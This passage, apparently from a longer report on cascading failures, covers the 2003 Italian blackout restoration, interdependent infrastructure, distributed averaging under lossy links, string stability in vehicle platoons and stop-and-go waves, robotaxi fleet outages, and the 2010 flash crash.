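Communication failures did affect the restoration. At 06:31, about three hours into the blackout, the control room in Rome lost all data from the areas around Florence and northern Rome, and did not get it back until 13:17. It later lost data from Naples and Palermo. UCTE says the first outage had little effect on restoration time, but the later ones complicated work in central and southern Italy.

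*Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models* (Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2008), which Buldyrev and colleagues cite for the blackout, also says that communication failures hampered the restoration. Its simulations include only the effect of power failures on the internet, not the reverse. The internet it models is the backbone for Italian research institutions, not the system that controls the grid. Although the Italian blackout is therefore good evidence that communication depends on power, it is weak evidence that failures spread back and forth between the two.

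### Dependencies that slow repairs

Danziger and Barabási (2020), in *Recovery Coupling in Multilayer Networks*, reach the same conclusion about Italy and report that convincing evidence of such back-and-forth cascades is also lacking for other infrastructure. They propose that networks often depend on each other for repairs instead. For example, a flooded road can keep crews from repairing a power cut, though it does not cause one.

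Danziger and Barabási collected records of more than 5 million American power outages from 2019. For most utilities, the number of repairs rose in proportion to the number of outages 95% of the time. After large storms and other disasters, repairs fell well short of that proportion. A shortage of crews could also explain the shortfall, so they looked at a storm that flooded roads around Houston in September 2019. More than 95% of outages over 30 km from a flooded road were fixed within ten hours, while 40% of those within 5 km took longer. A general shortage of crews should have slowed repairs everywhere, but outages far from the floods took no longer to fix than on ordinary days.

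The networks in this model can also collapse abruptly. If two networks need each other for repairs, both recover from small amounts of damage. But after a large enough disaster, neither can be repaired because the other is down, and both stay broken even if new damage is rare. A permanent collapse seems unlikely in practice because crews and power can come from outside. For example, by 06:30 most of north-western Italy had power again and was reconnected to the French grid.

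### Which dependencies need a local fallback

A node needs a local fallback for any input whose loss would make it stop working at once. For example, a communication node stops without electricity, so control systems for modern grids usually have batteries. A power station that loses contact with the control centre should keep running safely on local controls. It needs no fallback for data that only help it run better, because losing them leaves it no worse off than if it had never had the connection.

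A second power supplier is a weaker safeguard. In *Cascade of failures in coupled network systems with multiple support-dependent relations* (2010), a communication station works as long as at least one of its power stations does. This helps if only one power station fails, but two on the same grid may well fail together. Another option is to give communication priority when power is short. The control policy of Parandehgheibi and colleagues first identifies the unavoidable failures, then redistributes power so that every communication node still connected has enough and no line overloads.

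Giving only some nodes a fallback can prevent an abrupt collapse. In the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, with an average of four links per node, the collapse becomes gradual if at least half of the nodes can work without a partner. *Eradicating Catastrophic Collapse in Interdependent Networks via Reinforced Nodes* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2016) studies a different kind of backup, such as a neighbourhood generator, which lets a node and everything still attached to it work after being cut off from the largest part of their network. Nodes with this backup still need their partners, but giving it to a random 17.6% of nodes is enough to make the collapse gradual. If 35% of nodes need no partner, only about 1.5% need the backup, according to the paper's formula.

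These figures are probably optimistic, because the model ignores overloads and assumes that one backed-up node can support a fragment of any size. The required share also rises with the number of interdependent networks, to about 35% for three.

Equipment that can run without outside help may still need help to start, so restarting needs its own fallback. Cloud services that depend on one another can have the same problem. Italy's restoration plan relied on 24 hydroelectric and gas-turbine units that could start without the grid, and local crews could carry out the plan's first stages without communication. During the blackout, attempts to disconnect thermal units from the grid and keep them running just to power their own equipment succeeded for only eight of 31 units. UCTE says the restoration might have been faster if more of these attempts had succeeded.

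A fallback also has to last long enough. According to UCTE, the data from Florence and northern Rome disappeared three hours into the blackout because a telecom company's network had become unavailable. Backup batteries running down could explain the delay. Restoring power to the whole transmission grid took 13 and a half hours.

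## Machines that agree by averaging with their neighbours

In a network without a control centre, sensors may need to agree on a temperature estimate, robots on a heading, and computers on the time. The basic algorithm for reaching agreement is distributed averaging, also called consensus, in which each unit repeatedly moves its value towards its neighbours' values. Olshevsky's thesis, *Efficient Information Aggregation Strategies for Distributed Control and Signal Processing* (2010), describes averaging as a cornerstone of the best known methods for estimation, clock synchronisation and formation control over unreliable links.

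### How averaging works

At each step, unit i changes its value x_i by this rule:

new x_i = x_i + g × Σ (x_j - x_i)

The sum covers the unit's neighbours, and the gain g is the share of each difference that the unit corrects in one step. Suppose three thermometers stand in a row. B exchanges readings with A and C, while A and C hear only from B. With g = 0.25, their values change as follows:

| Step | A | B | C | Average |
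|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 22 |
| 1 | 17.0 | 21.5 | 27.5 | 22 |
| 2 | 18.1 | 21.9 | 26.0 | 22 |
| 3 | 19.1 | 22.0 | 25.0 | 22 |
| 10 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 22.4 | 22 |

In the first step, A moves up by a quarter of its gap to B. B moves down by 1 because of A and up by 2.5 because of C. The average stays at 22 because each link moves its two units by equal amounts in opposite directions.

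The rule settles because a unit with d neighbours weights each neighbour's value by g and its own by 1 - gd. These weights add up to 1, and if gd is below 1 they are all positive, so the new value lies between the smallest and largest of the old ones. The highest value in the network therefore cannot rise and the lowest cannot fall, and on a connected network the gap between them shrinks to zero. If the gain g is too high, the units overshoot. Two units with g = 1 swap values forever, and with g = 1.1 the gap between them grows by 20% at every step.

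How quickly the machines agree depends on how they are connected. Como and Fagnani (2015), in *From local averaging to emergent global behaviors*, report that the time to reach agreement on a ring grows with the square of the number of machines, so a ring ten times larger takes 100 times as long. On a well-connected random network, the time grows only with the logarithm of the number of machines.

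One faulty unit can pull all the others to its own value. If C keeps sending its reading of 30 but stops averaging in its neighbours' values, A and B both end up at 30. Como and Fagnani call such units stubborn nodes. If two stubborn nodes have different values, the rest of the network ends up spread out between those values.

### How unreliable links produce enormous jumps

Delays alone do not stop the units from agreeing, but they can make them agree on the wrong value. *Mean Square Stability of Consensus over Fading Networks with Nonhomogeneous Communication Delays* (Wang and Elia, 2008) derives a formula for that value. If every unit has d neighbours and every message takes τ steps, the units settle on the true average divided by 1 + gdτ. With two neighbours, g = 0.25 and a delay of four steps, this is a third of the true average. The result is too low because the formula counts the values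 from before the start as zero.

Wang and Elia's *Distributed Averaging Under Constraints on Information Exchange* (2012) shows that when delays, unreliable links and noise are combined, the units' values can follow a Lévy flight, a random walk of mostly small steps with an occasional enormous one. If messages can travel from any unit to any other, the jumps affect every unit, even when the unreliable links are all in one place.

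Their 2008 paper includes a simulation of four units in a ring. The gain was 1.06, messages took five steps to arrive, half of them got lost, and there was a little noise. The plot of 100,000 steps needs a scale from -300 to 300.

The mechanism appears even in a single number x that follows the rule x(t+1) = a(t)x(t) + noise. Suppose the multiplier a(t) is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. After one of each, x is three quarters of its old size, so it typically shrinks by about 13% a step. But the variance of x depends on the mean of a², which is (0.25 + 2.25)/2 = 1.25, so the variance grows without limit, by 25% a step.

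Rare runs of high multipliers account for this difference. The chance of drawing 1.5 ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, and this makes x 58 times larger. Drawing it twenty times in a row has a chance of about one in a million and makes x 3,325 times larger. Afterwards x usually shrinks back, until the noise and another run make it jump again.

The multipliers also determine the shape of the tail. Suppose the chance that x exceeds a large size s is C × s^(-κ), for constants C and κ. The noise hardly matters at this size, so x exceeds s after the next step if its previous value exceeded s/a, which has a chance of C × s^(-κ) × a^κ. For the distribution to stay the same from step to step, the average of a^κ, written E[a^κ], must be 1. Here κ = 1, since (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1. The chance of exceeding s therefore falls only as 1/s, so a jump ten times larger is only ten times rarer. The density has the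 exponent α = κ + 1 = 2, so even the mean size is infinite.

This is a third source of power laws, besides self-organised criticality and highly optimised tolerance. It requires only a multiplier that typically shrinks x but is sometimes above 1, without thresholds, a critical point or a designer. The exact values are not important. With multipliers of 0.5 and 1.2, for example, κ is about 3.6, so the variance is finite but the tail is still a power law.

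### From a random multiplier to a network

Two units are enough to show how averaging produces such a multiplier. Let D be the difference between their values. Suppose each message has a 50% chance of being lost and otherwise arrives without delay, and a unit that receives nothing keeps its value.

| Messages that arrive | Chance | New difference | With g = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | D | D |
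| One | 50% | (1 - g)D | -0.4D |
| Both | 25% | (1 - 2g)D | -1.8D |

With a gain of 1.4, the difference typically shrinks by about 27% a step, but its squared multiplier averages 1.14. Solving E[|a|^κ] = 1 gives a κ of about 1.6, which is below 2, so the variance is infinite.

The danger comes when both messages arrive. Each unit then corrects by more than the whole difference, much as two people in a corridor step aside in the same direction. With perfect links, this would happen at every step and an engineer would notice the mistake immediately. Losing half the messages hides the mistake most of the time. Wang and Elia similarly find that a unit is under the most stress when messages from all its neighbours arrive at once.

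When only one message arrives, one unit moves and the other stays still, so the average of the two shifts by gD/2. The rule does not restore the average, so these shifts add up. Since D has a heavy tail, so do the shifts, and the network's average performs a Lévy flight.

A single unit that tracks a moving object can have a similar problem. *Heavy-tails in Kalman filtering with packet losses* (Pezzutto, Schenato and Dey, 2019) studies the errors of the Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. Suppose the error grows by 50% whenever a measurement is lost and returns to normal when one arrives. If half the measurements are lost, κ is about 1.7 and the variance of the error is again infinite.

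### Gains and topologies that avoid the jumps

Wang and Elia (2008) calculate whether the variance that unreliable links add to a network dies out or compounds. Their result is a single number, somewhat like the branching ratio λ. The variance stays finite if this number is below 1 and grows without limit if it is above 1. In their four-unit example, it was 1.05. UCSB's *Consensus with Link Failures/Packet Losses* describes a condition of this type as both necessary and sufficient.

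For long, equal delays and networks in which every unit has the same pattern of links, the calculation gives simple limits on the gain:

| Neighbours per unit | Safe gain, whatever share of messages gets lost | Safe gain if half get lost | Gain at which even the mean may fail to settle, if half get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
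| 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Between the limits in the last two columns, the variance may be infinite even though the mean settles. A test of average behaviour alone would therefore miss the problem. The first limit is one divided by the number of neighbours, the same as for reliable links. Below it, each new value is a weighted average of earlier values, so no combination of lost messages can increase the differences.

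The danger comes from choosing a gain based on the messages that usually arrive, or from adding links without lowering the gain. A network with a gain of 0.4 is safe when each unit has two neighbours, but may not be when each has four and the links are fairly reliable. The follow-up, *Mitigation of complex behavior over networked systems* (2013), also finds that networks with more links tend to be more fragile at a fixed gain. Gossiping, in which units exchange values with only a few neighbours at a time, makes networks more robust.

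Units can avoid the problem by dividing a fixed total weight among their neighbours, as in Como and Fagnani's version of the rule. A unit that gains links then gives each neighbour less weight. But if units have different numbers of links, the network settles on an average in which units with more links count more. A sensor with four links would count twice as much as one with two.

A lower gain also makes the network slower. In the three-thermometer example, with g reduced from 0.25 to 0.05, the units need about 56 steps to get as close as they did in ten. The 2013 follow-up finds that a lattice is the most robust of the regular networks it studies, but averaging on a large lattice is slow because information has to pass through many units. *Distributed Averaging Algorithms Resilient to Communication Noise and Dropouts* (Wang and Elia, 2013) proposes a way to avoid relying on low gains alone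 by adding a feedback compensator, an extra part of the algorithm that offsets some of the effects of unreliable links.

The effect of random errors also depends on whether they change the total of the units' values. *Phase transitions in distributed control systems with multiplicative noise* (Allegra, Bamieh and colleagues, 2016) studies very large grids in which random errors multiply those values. In one version, the total stays the same because whatever one unit gives up another receives, as when computers hand jobs to one another. Such a grid can tolerate errors up to some threshold in one, two or three dimensions.

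In the other version, errors leave the total unchanged only on average. A three-dimensional grid still has a threshold, but lines and flat grids have none, so even tiny errors make the variance grow exponentially. Many real networks, such as sensors in a field or a line of vehicles, are close to one- or two-dimensional. In a line of vehicles, disturbances can also grow from one vehicle to the next.

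This differs from Wang and Elia's result that a low enough gain is always safe, because the two models have different kinds of error. In Wang and Elia's rule, a lost message leaves the unit's value unchanged, so units that already agree continue to agree unless noise separates them. In the second version of the grid, the errors scale with the value, so they push units apart even when all of them agree. A low gain that protects against lost messages may therefore not protect against these errors, which can include rounding. Allegra and colleagues call their model a "toy", though they expect its main features to be general.

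### How one failure changes the risk of others

*Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems* (Liu, Pandey and colleagues, April 2026) presents a method for estimating which units are at risk once one has failed. In its example, 20 robots use the averaging rule, with equal delays and random noise, to agree on a time to meet. A robot fails if its time is more than 4 units from the team's average.

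The method calculates how strongly the deviations of any two robots are correlated, given the topology, the delay and the noise. When a robot fails, the method uses its measured deviation to update the expected deviations of the others. The risk for each remaining robot is the average size of its worst 10% of deviations, given the failures so far. If another robot fails, the method updates the estimates with a short formula instead of repeating the whole calculation.

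| Topology | Where the risk is highest after one failure | Effect of number and place |
|---|---|---|
| Line | Next to the failed robot, falling quickly with distance | More failures widen the area at risk; neighbouring failures form one such area and separate ones form several |
| Ring | Near the failed robot, equally on both sides | Similar to a line, but more even if each robot has more links |
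| Star | At the central robot | Place matters only if the central robot is among the failures |
| Every robot linked to every other | The same for all | Only the number matters |

In the fully linked team, when one robot is 4 units late, the others are 0.2 units early on average. When seven robots are that late, the remaining 13 are 2.2 units early on average. The method measures deviations from the team's average, so they must add up to zero. Part of the estimated risk therefore results from this arithmetic and does not show that one robot caused another to change its plan.

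More links can increase the risk when messages are delayed, because the robots respond more strongly to old information. With the delay in the example, the variance of each robot's deviation in a fully linked team of 20 is about 11% above the minimum possible. With 31 robots it would be about 20 times the minimum, and with 32 the team would never settle. Reducing the gain on each link would help, but no topology or gain can bring the variance below a limit proportional to the delay.

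Liu and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the risk that one robot's failure creates for another, and in tests on 10,000 random networks the risk never fell below it. They did not test whether the model produces failures by itself, and with the settings in their main examples it practically never would. According to their formulas, the standard deviation is only about 0.018 even for the robot at the end of a line, so a deviation of 4 is more than 200 standard deviations. The first failure must come from something outside the model, such as a broken clock. The method then treats the measured deviation as if ordinary noise had caused it, which may give misleading estimates for the other robots.

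Liu and colleagues assume that links never fail, but unreliable links could make large deviations much more common. Their method would be difficult to extend to lost messages because it depends on variances and correlations, which do not exist once the variance is infinite.

### What the linear models leave out

All of these models are linear, so doubling a difference doubles the correction. Real machines have limits. A robot has a top speed, a sensor has a maximum reading, and clock software may not apply a very large correction. Such limits would truncate the power law. They could also stop a jump early, since a unit that can move only a fixed distance per step cannot keep multiplying its error by 1.5. But a limit set far above normal values would still allow large jumps.

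Wang and Elia's calculations also assume that messages are lost independently. Radio interference and congestion often block many messages in a row, and then many may get through at once. Such runs would change how often high multipliers follow one another, and therefore the exponent of the tail. The models also cover only units that exchange numbers, whereas language models influence one another through text.

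The evidence that averaging networks produce Lévy flights seems to come entirely from mathematics and simulation so far. Wang and Elia's example used a gain just above the safe limit, and a careful engineer would normally choose a lower gain. The effect is more likely where nobody keeps track of how many neighbours each unit has, for example because units join and leave.

If engineers recorded a heavy tail in a working network, it could have come from noise outside the network. Somarakis and Motee (2018), in *Aggregate Fluctuations in Networks with Drift-Diffusion Models Driven by Stable Non-Gaussian Disturbances*, study averaging on reliable links with heavy-tailed noise. In their model, the topology changes how widely the units' values spread but not the exponent of the tail. If unreliable links are the cause, the exponent should depend on the gain. Engineers could therefore lower the gain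 on a test network and record whether very large jumps become rarer relative to moderate ones.

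## Vehicle convoys and stop-and-go waves

When a driver on a busy motorway brakes, the driver behind usually brakes a moment later and often a little harder. Each driver reacts mainly to the car in front, so a change of speed travels backwards along the line, whereas machines that average with their neighbours influence one another in both directions. The change of speed may fade as it travels, or it may grow until cars far back have to stop.

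*String stable integral control design for vehicle platoons with disturbances* (2020) defines a line of vehicles as string stable if disturbances shrink as they pass along it, however long the line is. *Multi-Objective H∞ Control for String Stability of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2021) distinguishes this from ordinary stability, which concerns how a system behaves over time rather than how a response passes from one system to the next. A car can return smoothly to its normal speed after a disturbance and still pass a bigger disturbance to the car behind.

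### The gain per car

Suppose the car in front speeds up and slows down in a steady rhythm, by 1 km/h each way. The follower settles into the same rhythm, and the size of its swings in km/h is its gain, G. The gain depends on the frequency ω of the rhythm, so a car may smooth out quick jitters but enlarge slow waves. *Experimental study and modeling of the lower-level controller of automated vehicle* (2022) gives the usual condition for string stability, which is that G must be below 1 at every frequency above zero. *Integrated Longitudinal and Lateral Control for High-Speed Platooning of Articulated Vehicles* (2026) applies much the same test to a mathematical model of a leader and two followers.

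A gain slightly above 1 has little effect in a short line of cars but a large one in a long line. If each car enlarges a disturbance by 5% (a gain of 1.05), the disturbance is about 11 times larger after 50 cars and 131 times larger after 100. In a line travelling at 100 km/h, a 1 km/h drop in speed would grow enough to stop the 95th follower. With a gain of 0.95, less than a tenth of the drop would remain after 50 cars.

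The gain has a threshold at 1, like the branching ratio λ, but it describes the size of a disturbance rather than the number of failures. Exponential growth along the line does not produce a power law by itself, because equal disturbances in equal lines always end up the same size. A power law also needs randomness, such as lines of random length. If each car has a 95% chance of having another behind it, the chance that a disturbance grows by more than a factor of s falls roughly as 1/s, at least until cars begin to stop. Unreliable links add randomness to averaging networks in a similar way.

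### Jams without an obstacle

In 2008, Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues in Japan reported that a traffic jam can form without an obstruction. They put 22 cars on a single-lane circuit 230 metres long and had the drivers keep to a steady 30 km/h. According to Plus' *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model*, traffic flowed smoothly at first, then a wave began to travel backwards around the circuit. Some cars almost stopped, and others sped up to 40 km/h to catch the car in front.

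Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues (2009) report in *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* that the jam appeared after roughly ten minutes. The smooth flow before it was metastable, meaning it could last for a while but not survive a large enough fluctuation.

On a circuit, a short line of cars can behave like a long one because the wave passes through the same cars repeatedly. With a gain of 1.05 per car, a small disturbance would nearly triple each time it passed all 22. The experiment shows that a jam can form without an obstacle. It doesn't show what share of real jams form this way, because the researchers chose a density at which they expected smooth flow to be unstable, and drivers could not overtake or change lanes.

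### Constant distance and constant time gap

An automated car needs a rule for how far to stay behind the car in front. It can keep a constant distance, such as 20 metres, or a constant time gap, in which case the distance grows with speed. A simple controller sets the car's acceleration to

k × (actual gap - desired gap) + c × (speed of the car in front - own speed)

where k and c determine how strongly the car reacts. The desired gap is a fixed distance plus T times the car's own speed. T is the time gap, and T = 0 gives the constant-distance rule. The gain then follows from

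G² = (k² + c²ω²) / ((k - ω²)² + (c + kT)²ω²)

With T = 0, the top of this fraction is larger than the bottom whenever ω² is below 2k. Slow disturbances therefore grow from car to car under the constant-distance rule, whatever the values of k and c. With a time gap, G stays below 1 at every frequency if 2cT + kT² is at least 2. For k = 0.5 and c = 0.75 (in units of seconds), this requires a time gap of at least one second. A wave that repeats every 10.5 seconds would then change as follows:

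| Time gap | Gain per car | Size after ten cars, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| None (constant distance) | 1.43 | 35 |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.09 | 2.4 |
| 1 second | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| 1.5 seconds | 0.74 | 0.05 |

A time gap helps because a car needs less space in front as it slows down, so it can use up some of its gap instead of braking as hard as the car ahead. *Adaptive Estimation-Based Safety-Critical Cruise Control of Vehicular Platoons* (2023) also reports that a constant time gap can make a convoy string stable without any communication between cars. The formula leaves out delays in sensors, engines and brakes, which increase the time gap a real car needs. Longer gaps also take up road space, with each second adding 30 metres at 108 km/h.

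### What radio messages add

A car that relies on its own radar uses decentralised control and cannot respond until the gap or the relative speed has changed. In cooperative adaptive cruise control, cars also exchange radio messages, which makes the control distributed. A typical message contains the sender's acceleration, so the follower can start braking at almost the same moment as the sender.

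In the simple controller, adding the front car's acceleration to the follower's own lowers the gain under the constant-distance rule to exactly 1. Any time gap above zero then lowers it below 1, so cars can drive closer together. This assumes that messages arrive instantly. If they arrive late, the cars need some of the extra gap again.

Even the constant-distance rule can work if the convoy's leader sends messages to the other cars. Each car can then compare its position and speed with the leader's directly, without waiting for a change to pass through the cars in between. According to *On Disturbance Propagation in Vehicular Platoons with Different Communication Ranges* (2022), constant-distance convoys can be string stable if the leader broadcasts to all the other vehicles, but this is not guaranteed if the communication range is limited. However, the whole convoy then depends on one sender,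 and a wrong message would reach every car at once.

*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019) notes that experiments with connected cruise control have achieved string stability, even with some human drivers in the line. No car on sale at the time had this kind of connection.

### Cruise control in ordinary cars

Adaptive cruise control without radio messages is common, and tests suggest that it often enlarges disturbances. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, recorded how a 2015 luxury electric car followed another car and fitted a model to the data. The model was string unstable at the shortest and longest gap settings. It still damped some disturbances in convoys of moderate size, which is possible because the gain can be above 1 at some frequencies and below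 1 at others.

That study covers only one car, but *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (2022) reviews several convoy tests and also lists string instability among the findings on commercial systems. It attributes the instability to the manufacturers' algorithms rather than to adaptive cruise control itself, and adds that slopes make it worse.

Short gaps are probably only part of the explanation. A Nissan Rogue's three gap settings, for example, are about 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds, all longer than the one second in the example above. But a system that reacts more weakly needs a longer gap, at least 2.9 seconds with k = 0.1 and c = 0.2. Manufacturers may prefer gentle reactions because they feel more comfortable. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) say in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* that commercial systems mostly focus on safety and comfort rather than traffic flow.

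### One automated car among human drivers

One car that shrinks a stop-and-go wave enough can offset the growth caused by all the human drivers. On a ring with 20 human drivers who each enlarge the wave by 5%, the wave grows to 2.65 times its original size before it reaches the automated car. The wave dies out if the automated car passes on less than about 38% of it.

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested this with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre ring. They told the human drivers to close any gap that opened, so that the drivers wouldn't smooth out the waves themselves. After a wave had formed, one car began to drive more evenly. The researchers tried three methods:

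- In experiment A, software kept the car at a speed chosen by an observer and slowed it only when the gap ahead became too short.
- In experiment B, a trained driver did the same without automation.
- In experiment C, software estimated the average speed of traffic from the car's own speed over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap.

The table compares the first period with waves to the best period under control:

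| | Experiment A | Experiment B | Experiment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of speed (m/s) | 3.31 → 0.64 | 2.36 → 1.19 | 3.85 → 1.74 |
| Fuel (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 → 14.1 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
| Hard braking (events per car per km) | 8.58 → 0.12 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 9.66 → 2.47 |
| Traffic flow (cars per hour) | 1,827 → 2,085 | 1,828 → 2,008 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

Experiment A depended on a well-chosen speed. At 7.5 m/s, the automated car matched the traffic and rarely had to brake. When the observer raised the speed to 8 m/s, the car kept catching up with the one in front, and a wave formed again. Experiment C needed no observer, but a second wave appeared while the controller was running, and slightly fewer cars got through per hour.

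The best result in experiment A, fuel use of 14.1 litres, comes from just 55 seconds of driving. When the observer later returned to the same speed, fuel use was 16.7 litres, still about a third less than with waves. Each experiment lasted only seven to ten minutes. On a road with several lanes, other drivers could move into the gap the automated car leaves, which might cause new waves.

### A hundred cars on a highway near Nashville

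In November 2022, many of the same researchers tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. They fitted 100 cars, 97 of them Nissan Rogues, with equipment that took over the cruise control. Hired drivers steered, and cameras along four miles of the road recorded every vehicle.

Lee and colleagues used hierarchical control. A central speed planner combined commercial traffic data, which were about three minutes old, with reports that the test cars sent every second. The planner sent target speeds over the mobile network, and a controller in each car determined how to follow them safely. In the Rogues, the controller electronically pressed the cruise-control buttons.

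The cars did not remove the waves. The researchers had not expected them to, because so few vehicles on the road were automated. On 16 November, the controllers were on 38% of the time. That morning, one wave shrank as it passed two cars with their controllers on, grew as it passed four with their controllers off, and shrank again when it reached several cars with their controllers on. On 17 November, the controllers were on 78% of the time, and there were no areas of high fuel use as large as those on 16 November.

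This fits the theory but is weak evidence of a benefit. Traffic differs from day to day, and the researchers did not switch the controllers on and off at random. Drivers may have been more likely to turn them off in heavy traffic, which would make the controllers look better than they were. Lee and colleagues give no overall figure for fuel saved.

*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) examines a Toyota RAV4 that limited its acceleration to the lowest of three values: one for safety, one for reaching a target speed and one for anticipating the car in front. If the car lost contact with the speed planner, it could estimate a target speed from its own measurements.

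Speed variance was 50% lower over the 1.4 km behind the car than in front of it. This is a 29% fall in standard deviation, compared with 50% to 81% on the ring. The effect was strongest 200 to 400 metres behind the car, and waves reappeared at about 600 metres. The result comes from one car on one morning, and some of the difference between the traffic in front and behind could be chance.

Six hundred metres of dense traffic holds roughly 30 cars per lane if they are 20 metres apart. Hayat and colleagues expected 30 to 100 human drivers around each automated car. If each driver amplifies a wave by 5%, the automated car would have to pass on less than 23% of the wave to offset 30 drivers, and less than 1% to offset 100. Automated cars may therefore need to be near the upper end of the expected 1–3% of traffic to keep waves from growing back.

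### When a whole fleet stops

Many automated cars can also stop at about the same time without a wave passing between them. In spring 2026, more than 100 robotaxis operated by the Chinese company Baidu halted in Wuhan. Some passengers were stranded in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Police blamed a "system malfunction" and gave no details.

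This looks like a common-cause failure rather than a cascade. In a common-cause failure, one event or shared component stops many cars, each of which would have stopped even if the others had kept going, so 100 cars can fail even when λ is zero. The times of the failures may not distinguish the two, because a fault in a shared server could reach cars a few seconds apart and look like a chain. Checking whether cars far from any other stopped car were just as likely to stop would give better evidence. The 1990 AT&T outage had elements of both, since every switch had the same flaw but each restart helped trigger others.

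On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark, and Waymo robotaxis got stuck at junctions. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports Waymo's explanation that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human team for confirmation. According to the company, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that replies were delayed, which added to the congestion.

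The blackout was a common cause, but the cars also affected one another because they relied on the same human team, and each request could lengthen the wait for the others. This would have become a cascade if the resulting congestion had led other cars to request help.

Clark (2026) reports in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* that Waymo cars got stuck in holiday gridlock on 4 July 2026, some with flat batteries. The gridlock was again an outside cause that affected the cars together, though a car with a flat battery can block others.

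String stability offers little protection against failures that share a common cause. To limit these, operators could install new software on a few cars first and make sure that every car can pull over without outside help. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail.

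## Trading algorithms and the flash crash of May 2010

A trading program can affect every other program in a market, because they all respond to the same prices and trading volumes. On 6 May 2010, such reactions helped turn one large sale into a crash. The Dow Jones index of US shares fell by nearly 1,000 points and then regained much of the loss. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the fall briefly erased $1 trillion in market value.

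### From one sell order to 300 securities

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of US shares. The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC. A mutual fund company wanted protection against a fall in the shares it owned, so it used a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

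| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The program starts selling. Buyers include high-frequency traders, whose software trades very often and holds little for long |
| 2:32–2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts |
| Shortly before the pause | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price drops further |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
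| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the level that morning. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and begins to rise |
| 2:47:54 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture trade at one cent |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

The fall spread to shares through arbitrage traders, who profit from price differences between markets. They bought cheap E-minis and sold shares or funds that track the same index. Many shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level.

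### Programs that followed their rules

The sell program was part of a feedback loop because it sold in proportion to trading volume. In the three days before the crash, about 99 E-mini contracts changed hands per second. At that rate, 9% of volume would have been about 530 contracts a minute, and the whole order would have taken well over two hours. On 6 May the program sold about 2,600 a minute before the pause, almost five times as fast.

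High-frequency traders added to the volume by quickly reselling contracts, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. Suppose each contract the program sells is traded m times, counting the original sale and every resale. The program then responds by selling 0.09 × m more contracts. This number is a branching ratio, and it exceeds 1 if each contract changes hands more than 11 times. The value of m on 6 May is unknown, and worries about European government debt had already raised volume. But *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (Kyle, 2014) also argues that hot-potato trading sped up the sell order.

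Other rules contributed to the fall in different ways:

| Program or trader | Rule | Effect while prices fell |
|---|---|---|
| Sell program | Sell 9% of recent volume | Sold faster as volume rose |
| High-frequency traders | Hold few contracts, and only briefly | Resold what they had bought, which raised volume and put pressure on the price |
| Market makers, who buy and sell throughout the day | Limit the risk of holding contracts | Some withdrew, so each sale moved the price further |
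| Arbitrage traders | Buy in the cheaper market and sell in the dearer one | Supported the E-mini but passed the selling on to shares |
| Stop-loss orders | Sell once the price reaches a set level | Pushed prices down, which could trigger more stop-loss orders |

The trading algorithms all appear to have worked as designed. The flash crash did not require a software flaw like the one in AT&T's switches in 1990. Arbitrage normally acts as negative feedback by bringing prices in two markets back together. On 6 May it also moved selling pressure from one market to another, much as the loss of a power line shifts load to other lines on a grid.

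### What high-frequency traders did

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) analysed every regular E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May by account. They identified traders who bought and sold all day while holding few contracts, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. They used only data from the three days before the crash for this classification, so a trader's behaviour on 6 May could not affect it.

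The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never more than 1,500. During the fall, investors reducing their holdings sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors adding to theirs bought. The high-frequency traders could not have absorbed that much without changing their strategy, and they did not change it. The statistical relationship between their trades and price movements was about the same during the fall as on the previous days, while the relationship for market makers changed.

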